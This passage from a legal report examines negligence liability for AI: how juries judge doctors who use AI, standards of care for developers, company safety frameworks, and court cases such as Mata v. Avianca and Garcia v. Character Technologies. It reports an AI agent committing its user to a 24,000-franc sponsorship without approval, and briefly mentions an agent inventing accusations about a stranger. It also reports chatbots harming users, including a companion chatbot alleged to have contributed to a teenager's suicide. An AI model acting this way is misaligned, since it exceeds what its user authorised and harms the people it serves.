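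Deliberation could change the results considerably. Suppose half of the public would side with the patient when the AI also missed the bleed. Among twelve randomly chosen jurors, there would be about a 39% chance that at least seven favoured the patient at the start. If 73% of the public would side with the patient, the chance would be about 92%. If the initial majority usually prevailed, a 23-point difference between individuals could therefore become a difference of more than 50 points between juries. But discussion could also lead jurors to notice that they were judging the radiologist with hindsight.

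The percentages are probably a poor guide to how often patients win. The evidence Peters collected suggests that real jurors give doctors the benefit of the doubt, but more than half of Bernstein's participants, who had very little evidence to go on, sided with the patient even when there was no AI. The differences between versions of the same case are more informative.

Most claims settle before trial, but expected verdicts still affect how much they settle for. If a patient would receive $1 million for winning at trial, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 73% makes the claim worth about $230,000 more, ignoring legal costs. An insurer that trusted the experiments might pay more to settle a claim involving a dismissed warning, and then tell the hospitals it insures to investigate every warning. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, told Penn State that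 such results could help hospitals decide whether to settle. The experiments could thus create a de facto rule even if real juries would have behaved differently.

Real verdicts would be better evidence, but Bettelheim reports that there are few established precedents on AI in fields such as radiology. A useful comparison would need lawsuits over similar injuries and mistakes, including cases where the doctor overruled a correct AI warning, cases where the AI made the same mistake as the doctor, and cases where no AI was used. Researchers would need roughly 70 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the brain-bleed experiment. They would also need to know what the AI showed the doctor and whether jurors heard its error rate.

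Even then, verdicts alone could mislead. If insurers settled most claims involving dismissed AI warnings, only the claims that were easiest to defend would reach a jury. Patients might then win these trials no more often than others, even though the warnings had made settlements much more expensive. Researchers would also need insurers' records of settled and abandoned claims.

The most direct test of whether liability encourages doctors to defer to AI would compare doctors who wrongly overruled it with doctors who wrongly followed it. If patients with similar injuries recovered money more often, or in larger amounts, from the doctors who overruled it, Froomkin and colleagues would be right that liability encourages deference. Testing Selbst's prediction that careful users escape liability would require looking only at errors that a careful doctor could not have detected. The prediction would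 be right if patients usually recovered nothing from doctors who followed AI in those cases.

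## Whose practice sets the benchmark for AI companies

If reasonable care means doing what the industry does, the few companies that build general-purpose AI models partly set the standard they are judged by. A jury can compare a radiologist with thousands of others, but each of these companies has only a handful of rivals, all of them still working out their methods.

How far AI companies' own practices set the benchmark depends on which standard of care a court applies. Under ordinary reasonable care, a jury can find the whole industry careless, but under a professional standard it traditionally decides only whether the company departed from accepted practice.

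### Whether AI developers are professionals

Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) examines which standard of care suits the people who build AI. Choi argues that doctors and lawyers have their own standard because some patients die and some clients lose their cases even when the professional does everything right, and jurors are too quick to blame someone. Degrees, licences and prestige do not explain the separate standard, he says, because courts first applied it to doctors when medicine had little prestige and its training was still unsettled.

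Choi would therefore use the professional standard when three conditions hold:

- Practitioners have to rely on judgment because the science is uncertain.
- That uncertainty makes some bad outcomes unavoidable.
- Society needs the service even so.

AI developers partly meet the first condition. They choose a model's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, without fully understanding why some choices work. But they mostly reuse software and settings that have worked before, and the training process configures the model automatically. Choi also thinks AI errors are easier to measure than errors in conventional software, so experts may eventually agree on basic practices. Developers meet the second condition more clearly, because a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong.

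On the third condition, Choi compared AI with early aviation. Under American law, aircraft operators were once strictly liable for crashes, partly because flying was not yet "a common or an essential means of transportation". He thought AI was at a similar stage and recommended strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply the professional standard to work on which experts still disagreed, and ordinary reasonable care to the rest.

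That conclusion quickly became outdated. AI is now common, though people disagree about whether it is essential, and becoming common was one of the two ways aviation could lose the label. In his later essay on negligence, Choi starts from fault and leaves strict liability to those who think AI isn't ready for public release. He suggests that the professional standard may fit better while practices are changing fast. Under that standard, AI experts would have to testify about what companies actually do, and courts could still punish practices that nobody defends.

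Courts may not agree to apply the professional standard to AI engineers. Hurwitz and Lu point out that it mostly applies to self-regulating professions, whose members can lose their licences as well as be sued. AI engineers are not licensed. Choi acknowledges that the current restatement of American tort law identifies professions by traits such as education and licensing, though he thinks this is a mistake.

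Sharma (2025) sees some value in Choi's approach but thinks it leaves out most of what makes a profession work. She argues that without self-governing institutions and a change of culture, a different standard of care is unlikely to reform how people develop AI.

The choice would also affect who pays. If AI developers are ordinary employees, their employer shares liability for their carelessness and has a reason to insure against it. As professionals, they would probably need malpractice insurance, individually or as a group, and Choi notes that no such insurance exists. He also considers two stricter duties, one of loyalty, like a trustee's, and one of "utmost care", like an innkeeper's. He finds it unclear what either would require a developer to do differently.

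### One lawsuit under both standards

In *AI Misfeasance or AI Malpractice?* (2024), a review of Choi's article for the online journal Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof considers what the choice of standard would mean for OpenAI. In March 2023 the company publicly described the harms it expected from its models and its efforts to reduce them. Under ordinary reasonable care, a jury could decide that those efforts were inadequate, or that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT so widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could argue that it could not be liable because it was doing far more than most similar companies.

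Suppose that late in a long conversation, a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a common medicine, and the user's liver fails. The company had tested for such advice only in short conversations, and its four rivals had not tested for it at all. Testing long conversations and fixing the problem would have prevented 20 such injuries, at an average loss of $400,000 each. The company is negligent under the Hand formula, because these precautions would have cost $2 million and prevented $8 million in harm, but it wins under a professional standard, because it did more than its rivals.

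Now suppose that all four rivals do test long conversations, but that the test would cost this company $20 million because its product works differently. The results are reversed:

| The company skipped a test that | Ordinary reasonable care | Professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| costs $2 million and no rival runs | Breach | No breach |
| costs $20 million and every rival runs | Probably no breach, though custom counts against it | Probably breach |

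A professional standard is lenient only while the industry's practice is poor. When Crootof wrote in 2024, companies had few shared norms for releasing models responsibly. Several now publish safety frameworks that describe the tests they run before a release, so a professional standard would require more today than it would have then.

A standard of care based on industry custom would give no company a legal reason to take more precautions than its rivals, because matching them would already protect it from liability. The small number of AI developers makes this worse. If three of five developers drop a test, skipping it becomes the majority practice, whereas no single hospital can change what counts as normal medicine. An ordinary reasonable-care standard avoids this problem, although jurors who know the injury happened may overestimate how obvious the danger was.

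Crootof worries that a judge's choice of standard can become a precedent that is hard to undo, unlike a jury's case-by-case decision about whether conduct was reasonable. She also doubts that a court must use one standard for everything a developer does. A court could, for example, defer to experts on which training method to use and apply ordinary reasonable care to whether the company read its users' injury reports. This approach seems the most sensible because it limits deference to decisions on which experts disagree.

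### Comparing an AI with people and other AI

A court could instead look at how often the AI hurts people. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that a human benchmark would be too low, since AI should outperform people at many tasks, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare with one another. He would therefore compare each system's injury rate with the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same activity. A system with a higher rate would be negligent.

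Suppose that people drive 900 million miles a year in a city and cause 4 injuries per million miles. Company A's driverless cars cover 80 million miles at 1 injury per million, and company B's cover 20 million at 3 per million. The combined rate is

$$\frac{900 \times 4 + 80 \times 1 + 20 \times 3}{1{,}000} = 3.74$$

Company B passes, although its cars are three times as dangerous as company A's. If people later drive only 100 million of the miles, company A's cars 720 million and company B's 180 million, the combined rate falls to 1.66. Company B then fails, even though its cars are no more dangerous than before. Diamantis counts this as a strength, because the standard becomes stricter as AI improves and spreads.

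The rule wouldn't always have the other effect he expects, which is to encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. In the first year, company B could legally win passengers from company A, and each mile driven by B's cars instead of A's would make the city's roads more dangerous.

A rate also doesn't show whether a particular injury was easy to prevent. If company A ignored a known fault that it could have fixed for $1,000, and the fault injured a cyclist, it would probably be liable under ordinary negligence law, but its good overall record would protect it under Diamantis's benchmark.

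The benchmark works best where someone can measure both the injuries and the activity, as with driving, though a court would still have to compare similar roads. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody knows how often people give each other dangerous advice. It would hardly work at all for rare disasters, since a model might have a perfect record until it helped someone cause one.

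### Four design requirements for AI agents

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can use tools such as email or payment systems. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

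Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer takes reasonable care by building four things into an agent:

- *Constraint verification gates*: before doing anything irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect other people, the agent describes the action and waits for the user's approval.
- *Epistemic transparency*: when a user might rely on a recommendation for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
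- *Runtime grounding*: during a long task or a sensitive conversation, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- *Forensic logging*: the developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, tool use and approvals. If records are missing, a court may assume the worst.

In the Davos case, the first requirement would have stopped the agent before it agreed to the payment. Parts of the standard are already industry practice. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can ask for approval before riskier operations. But Yao notes that these checks address technical risks, such as running a command, and that a legal risk, such as signing a contract, may not trigger them. A court that looked only at custom could therefore set a standard that doesn't cover the most expensive mistakes.

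This standard's main advantage is that jurors can see whether a feature exists without understanding how the model works. But the feature may do little good. Doctors ignore drug warnings when there are too many, and users would probably start approving everything if an agent asked them fifty times a day. Yao reduces this problem by requiring approval only for high-risk actions. A user who knowingly turns off the checks could bear part of the blame, but that choice wouldn't excuse a design that let the agent invent accusations about a stranger.

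A patient, customer or bystander who wanted a court to use Yao's standard would need an expert witness to connect it to accepted practice. Hurwitz and Lu cite the California case *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), in which the claim failed because the expert offered only a personal opinion that the standards should be higher.

### How a written standard reaches a jury

Technical standards are easier to introduce in court because an organisation has already agreed on them. Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to treat AI standards as evidence, not as safe harbours that protect any company that complies. The parties usually argue first about whether the jury may hear of the standard at all.

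A standard's relevance in court can depend on whom it addresses. American workplace-safety rules apply to employers, so some judges have excluded them from lawsuits against the makers of machines. AI companies will be able to make similar arguments, because a standard for hospitals that deploy a model may not help a jury judge the company that trained it.

A standard's date also affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Suppose that in 2027 a standards body first recommends testing chatbots in long conversations. Someone injured in 2026 could use the recommendation to help show that such tests were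 possible, but would need other evidence that developers already knew the tests were necessary.

Courts may also consider who wrote a standard and how. A federal court in Georgia trusted an international standard partly because it was developed carefully. In a Wisconsin case, by contrast, there was evidence that the committee might not have represented a broad cross-section of interests. This scrutiny is a useful check on an industry that writes its own rules, because a plaintiff could tell the jury if employees of the leading AI companies dominated a committee.

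A defendant may lose even when the jury hears about a standard that supports its case. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge let the company cite an engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. Tesla argued that its system was at a level where the driver must supervise at all times. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

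Many current AI standards would help a jury even less, because they describe how a company should manage risk without setting an acceptable level of it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers, for example, how an organisation assesses risks and documents its decisions. A company can be certified under it and still release a dangerous product. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a companion app for young people whose developer had a governance process that did not cover how to respond when a user talked about self-harm.

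Only a legislature can reliably make compliance with a standard a defence against liability. Under a Texas statute, a carmaker that met federal safety standards is presumed not liable, but the injured person can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. Michigan went further by protecting the makers of federally approved drugs from liability in all but a few specified situations, but it has since repealed that rule. AI companies that want certainty from standards would need a law like one of these. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official standards is presumed to have complied with the Act, but not to have taken reasonable care towards an injured person.

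### Standards informed by regulators

In *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (2019), Pasquale argues that regulators should supply much of the detail that judges lack. His main concern is bad training data. In one study, software identified possible skin cancers better than 58 dermatologists, but researchers worried that such software might work less well on darker skin. A judge has no obvious way to decide how many images of dark skin the training data should include. A regulator could study the question and publish a minimum, and a court could then decide whether the developer had met it.

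Pasquale would make companies compensate people harmed by faulty data, and would add punitive damages for companies that use such data repeatedly or wilfully. He points to medical privacy, where federal rules on health data exist alongside state lawsuits for breach of confidentiality. Serious failures there can lead to lawsuits, the lawsuits can prompt new rules, and the rules can then raise the standard of care. He therefore opposes sharply reducing the role of either lawsuits or regulation, for example through premature preemption.

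The plan depends on regulators writing rules specific enough to use, and the main American guidance on AI risk is not yet that specific. Choi notes that the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lists broad values such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". According to the framework, experts have also not agreed on reliable ways to measure these risks, so two experts could both cite it and reach opposite conclusions.

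Choi suggests, more modestly, listing the worst practices first. Cybersecurity bodies have begun to do this for their field. Experts who can't agree on the best way to test a medical chatbot might still agree that nobody should release one without testing it. Such a list would give juries something definite and would be hard for the industry to weaken, but it would not push good companies to improve.

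### What companies and governments have put in writing

Without detailed rules, lawyers for injured people will look at each company's internal policies and public statements. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns that they may present these as a duty that the company set for itself and then failed to meet. Och is a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, a firm that defends companies.

One ambitious argument is that an AI company that publishes a safety framework takes on a legal duty to follow it. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts usually accept this only if someone relied on the promise or the company's conduct increased the risk. In *In re Syngenta* (2017), a case about financial losses in the corn trade, a federal court rejected such an argument about an industry policy. Most people injured by an AI model have never read its developer's framework, so they would struggle to show they relied on it.

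The easier argument is that the framework is evidence of breach. If a company wrote that it would test each model for a certain danger, it knew about the danger and thought the test was feasible. Skipping the test then looks careless. Courts treat a company's own rules as relevant but not decisive, so the company can still argue that the test went beyond what reasonable care requires.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, makes some of these documents compulsory. Yao describes it as requiring developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks, manage risks and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. Injured people cannot sue under it, but they could try to use a violation as evidence in a negligence case. A court would probably not treat the violation as negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se, because companies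 largely write their own frameworks and courts tend to reserve that treatment for specific rules, such as a requirement to use headlights at night.

A second California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit, as a complete defence, that the AI acted autonomously. The law does not settle what reasonable care requires.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by writing the duty itself into a statute. As quoted by Choi, it referred to a developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The bill would have helped settle whether developers owe a duty to strangers in a disaster, which is still uncertain under ordinary negligence law. But it would have left the harder question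 of what counts as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" to developers' own protocols and the courts. Choi points out that courts can still recognise such a duty without legislation.

The most recent text is the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for later legislation (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so breaking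 it would not in itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

The accord could still be useful evidence. If the six companies carry out the audits they agreed to, a developer that skips such audits will struggle to argue that they are impractical. The signatories could also use the accord in their defence, by telling a jury that they kept commitments the government had helped to arrange. That defence should be stronger if their controls and audits were thorough.

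### Whether companies will promise less

If written promises can become evidence, a company has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose one developer promises 30 days of outside testing before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". Both release a model after 20 days of outside testing, and both models injure someone in the same way. The first developer faces greater legal risk for the same conduct, because its victim can show the jury a broken promise, while the second developer's victim has to find an expert to say what testing was appropriate.

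Och advises companies to keep their policies realistic, matched to the level of risk and demonstrably effective in practice, instead of "purely aspirational". A company following this advice could harmlessly drop promises that nobody intends to keep, since they protect no one and may mislead the public. It would be worse if fear of an occasional lapse led a company to drop a demanding commitment that it usually kept. Her advice shows that defence lawyers see the danger, but it isn't evidence that AI companies have weakened their frameworks.

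Vagueness can also hurt a company in court, because a company that has written little down will find it harder to show that it had a sensible safety process. Hurwitz and Lu also find that courts generally refuse punitive damages against defendants who complied with recognised standards. Specific promises are therefore risky mainly for companies that might break them, and a developer that can prove it completed 30 days of testing is better off than one that can only say its testing was appropriate.

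Judges could reduce the remaining risk by telling jurors that a company's policy may require more than the law does. In the example, the jury would then decide whether releasing the model after 20 days was careless, and it should reach the same answer for both developers. But jurors may find it hard to ignore a broken promise, and many cases settle before a judge can instruct the jury.

A specific minimum that applied to every developer would work better, because no company could gain an advantage by being vague. SB 53 requires a framework but leaves much of its content to the company, so a developer can comply with a cautiously worded one. The White House accord leaves room for later legislation, which could fill some of that gap if it set definite requirements, such as how much time outside testers must have with a model. Even then, a company would have little legal reason to promise more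 than the minimum, since future plaintiffs could quote any further promise against it.

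## Whether courts set rules sooner than regulators

A court can act as soon as somebody is hurt, while a legislature may debate a new technology for years. Lima (2026), in *How US Liability Law Is Becoming The Primary Regulator Of AI*, contrasts more than a decade of policy debate with the growing importance of lawsuits. Whether courts set rules before regulators depends on the dates of the harm, the lawsuit, the first ruling on what care was required, and the first binding public rule. Courts were quick to set rules for lawyers but have been much slower for doctors and chatbot companies.

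### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee. On March 1, 2023, his lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and when the judge asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. On June 22, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), he accepted that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate.

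The court needed less than four months because it already had a rule to apply. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its legal arguments after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". That wording resembles the negligence standard, but a judge can enforce the rule without an injury, an expert witness or a separate lawsuit. Castel also found bad faith because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

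Professional guidance came a year later, in July 2024, when the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512. In this advisory opinion, the ABA wrote that how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task, but that lawyers must review the output, including citations, before giving it to a court.

The English High Court was stricter in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister for a man seeking housing had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court. It also told the leaders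 of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent it, because guidance alone had not worked, and said it would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

Judges have kept enforcing the duty since then. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts for relying on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The penalties have grown, but lawyers have much the same duty as in 2023 to check that the cases they cite exist and support their argument.

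None of these rulings came from a negligence suit. The opposing party wastes money looking for fictitious cases but normally can't sue the lawyer for negligence, because a lawyer owes the other side no duty of care. The client can sue, but has to prove that real citations would have changed the outcome. Mata would have struggled to prove that, because Castel dismissed his claim the same day for being filed too late.

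Disciplinary rules can still influence later negligence cases. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a violation does not by itself give a client a claim, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care. A client whose lawyer lost a good case by citing invented decisions could therefore use *Mata* to show breach.

The speed of these rulings is a poor guide to how quickly courts could set rules for other uses of AI. A judge can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, the evidence is already in the court's file, and the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check. But when software misses a tumour, the patient may not know for years, and experts will then disagree about whether a careful radiologist would have seen it.

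### Medical claims without a ruling

Negligence claims over medical AI are still new in England. In its guidance on AI, NHS Resolution calls the technology "relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks hospitals to report potential claims early. It is hard to tell how many claims NHS Resolution has received. Its *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities* records a request for the number of claims caused mainly by technology, software or AI. NHS Resolution listed the request under the three causes in that title, none of which distinguishes AI claims from claims over a broken scanner or a lost file.

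NHS Resolution acknowledges that no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI tools. In the United States, Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on duty, causation or how to divide liability when patients blame an AI tool for an injury.

The closest American ruling is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Alabama heart-screening case, where the court held that under the licence the developer had no duty of care over diagnosis. The ruling shows developers how to write a licence but gives doctors no guidance on how carefully to check the software. It also fits poorly with the view of Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible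 for what it does. Some early rulings support his view, but few cases have reached a final judgment.

Even a strong claim takes years to resolve. LaVerne Thompson suffered brain damage in November 1987, and the appeal court ruled on the missing carbon dioxide monitor in 1990. Barbara Helling learned that she had glaucoma in 1968 and won in 1974. The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla* happened in April 2019, and the jury reached its verdict in August 2025. At that pace, if a patient's tumour went undetected in 2026 and the patient discovered the mistake immediately, a ruling could be expected between 2029 and 2032, and the hospital would probably have replaced the software by then.

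Regulators have acted before courts on some questions. The US anti-discrimination rule requiring physicians to make reasonable efforts against biased algorithms applied from May 2025, before any court had decided what a careful doctor should do about them. Medical device rules also require companies to get clearance for many diagnostic tools before selling them. But the US Food and Drug Administration oversees only software that counts as a medical device, and Bettelheim reports that the agency is still considering whether AI devices need a new framework.

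*AI scribes*, which listen to consultations and write the notes, can fall outside medical device rules. In England, the patients' watchdog Healthwatch found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The health service was using 27 of these products, none of them regulated as a medical device. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that such mistakes are hard to detect and could lead to lawsuits. Harm from scribes may come before a court rules on them or a regulator writes specific rules for them.

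For now, the most detailed instructions to English hospitals come from NHS Resolution, which pays claims against them. It tells hospitals to record which version of each AI tool was in use at a given time, document why staff followed or overrode its recommendations, and watch for *drift*, a change in performance over time. It says clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It also says hospitals should make sure that suppliers have enough insurance and that contracts allow hospitals to recover money from them.

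These instructions could become de facto rules without a court judgment, but they are weaker than a commercial insurer's conditions because a hospital doesn't lose its cover by ignoring them. NHS Resolution will still cover a negligence claim if an employee treating an NHS patient used AI in an unapproved way, which protects patients' compensation.

Britain's regulators are still working on a broader framework. A commission set up to advise the government published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) from the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices. It recommended staged authorisation, like the "L-plates" that learner drivers display, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. By early October the government had accepted all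 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), but accepting them doesn't create binding duties. Clyde & Co expected a public consultation in late 2026 on whether product liability law should cover software, with any change some way off.

American hospitals and AI companies are negotiating who will control AI agents and who will be responsible for them. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" over these questions. He says the healthcare provider is currently liable in most states. Utah was considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. Contracts and insurance policies may therefore determine who pays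 for harm well before a court rules on what counts as careful use.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida that February. She alleged that its chatbots, which play fictional characters, had drawn him into a harmful relationship and contributed to his death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to continue.

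On the negligence claim, Conway accepted that the company could owe users a duty of care, because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. She also let the mother argue that the app was a defective product, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and that the company had broken Florida's law against deceptive business practices. She wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech at that stage.

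But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the facts alleged are true, so Conway didn't decide whether Character Technologies had been careless or which safeguards would have been enough. The parties had agreed to settle by January 2026, which left both questions open.

Two state legislatures were more specific. New York passed a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, the month of Conway's ruling, and it took effect that November. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. A similar California law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

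| Problem | Harm in the leading case | Lawsuit | First ruling on care | First binding public rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations (US) | March 2023 | None needed | June 2023, under court rules | Rule 11, already in force |
| Companion chatbots (US) | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025, preliminary | November 2025, New York |
| Doctors' use of AI (England) | No decided case | None decided | None | Device rules from 2002; AI framework pending |

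In the chatbot case, the court ruled six months before New York's law took effect, but the law was the first to set out what companies had to do. The lawsuit may have helped produce the law, since legislators knew about Setzer's death. Character Technologies also stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before it settled. By then the company faced lawsuits, new laws and bad publicity, so the dates can't show which mattered most.

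State governments have since brought their own cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. This is mainly a deception claim, which normally falls under consumer-protection law. If the states win on that ground, the rulings would limit what OpenAI may say about ChatGPT but might do less to establish how carefully the company must design it.

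OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. *Raine v. OpenAI*, over a California teenager's suicide, includes claims of negligence and claims that ChatGPT is defective. A jury could find for the family on the product claims alone, without deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

### Postponed rules in Europe and Colorado

Legislators often postpone the dates when rules take effect. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include human oversight and keeping logs.

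The EU abandoned a separate attempt to help people prove negligence. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law. The new Product Liability Directive will help only victims who can show a defect.

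Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by automated systems. The legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement applies from January 1, 2027. Nguyen and colleagues note that it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases over important automated decisions. For example, if a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 and found the employer 70% responsible, the employer would owe $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The provision does not cover other kinds of harm, such as when software misses a patient's tumour.

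These delays strengthen the case for negligence law, which is already in effect. A hospital that used AI carelessly in 2024 could be liable, but it may have had no way of knowing what a court would later consider careless. So although the duty of care exists before any regulation does, regulators may specify what it requires sooner than courts do.

### How a statute can end a negligence claim

Legislators can also stop courts from developing rules. In the United States, their most powerful method is *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, including court-made liability. Two decisions on medical devices show how much preemption depends on what the regulator has examined.

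In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the manufacturer of a balloon catheter that had burst in his coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device through its most demanding review, and a federal statute barred states from adding to the federal requirements for it. The US Supreme Court held that duties under negligence law count as state requirements, so the statute blocked his negligent design claim. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the agency had cleared mainly because it was similar to an older device. Most AI medical devices have come through that less demanding route, so *Riegel* protects few of their makers, and it doesn't protect the doctors who use them.

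Preemption can also defeat a claim that a defendant should have adopted a new device. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car argued that it should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose among several safety systems so that airbags would be phased in. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a state-law duty to install airbags would conflict with that policy.

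The same reasoning could apply to medical AI. Suppose a federal agency let hospitals choose between AI and a second radiologist while it compared the results. A hospital that chose the second radiologist could argue that a state jury cannot penalise it for not using AI. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, a jury could have decided that the whole industry was too slow to adopt the technology.

A *safe harbour* is less drastic. The injured person can still sue, but the defendant has a defence if it took the steps listed in the statute. If a statute protected any company that tested its chatbot in short conversations, a company could know that the chatbot became dangerous in long ones, do nothing and still win. A statute can avoid this by only presuming that a company that took the listed steps used reasonable care. The victim can then rebut the presumption by showing that the steps were plainly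 inadequate. Colorado's original law used this kind of presumption for cases brought by the state.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would have created a safe harbour giving AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used their product for a client. To qualify, developers would have had to publish information about the product's design, performance and limits. Professionals would have remained liable for their own mistakes. The American Medical Association has proposed roughly the reverse, a shield for doctors.

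Broad immunity can keep courts from developing negligence law for decades. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A year later, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court used it to reject a man's claim that the company had been too slow to remove false and damaging posts about him. American courts have therefore said little about how quickly a careful website should act on a complaint. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes itself, and Character Technologies relied on free-speech arguments rather than Section 230.

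The argument for preemption is good when a regulator has studied the same risk. A jury sees the one patient whom a device injured, while the regulator can also consider the patients it helped, and a company can follow one national rule more easily than fifty state rules. The argument is much weaker if Congress blocks state law without replacing it, because nobody would have decided what care the company should take.

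### What Congress has and hasn't done

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Even that ban would probably still have allowed ordinary negligence claims, because it exempted general laws that treat AI the same as comparable technology.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't abolish negligence claims, but this one also asked for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. The proposal called on Congress to override state AI laws that are too burdensome but to preserve general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. It also recommended barring states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Depending on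 the wording, that could stop the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack from bringing a negligence claim that the developer ignored obvious signs of misuse.

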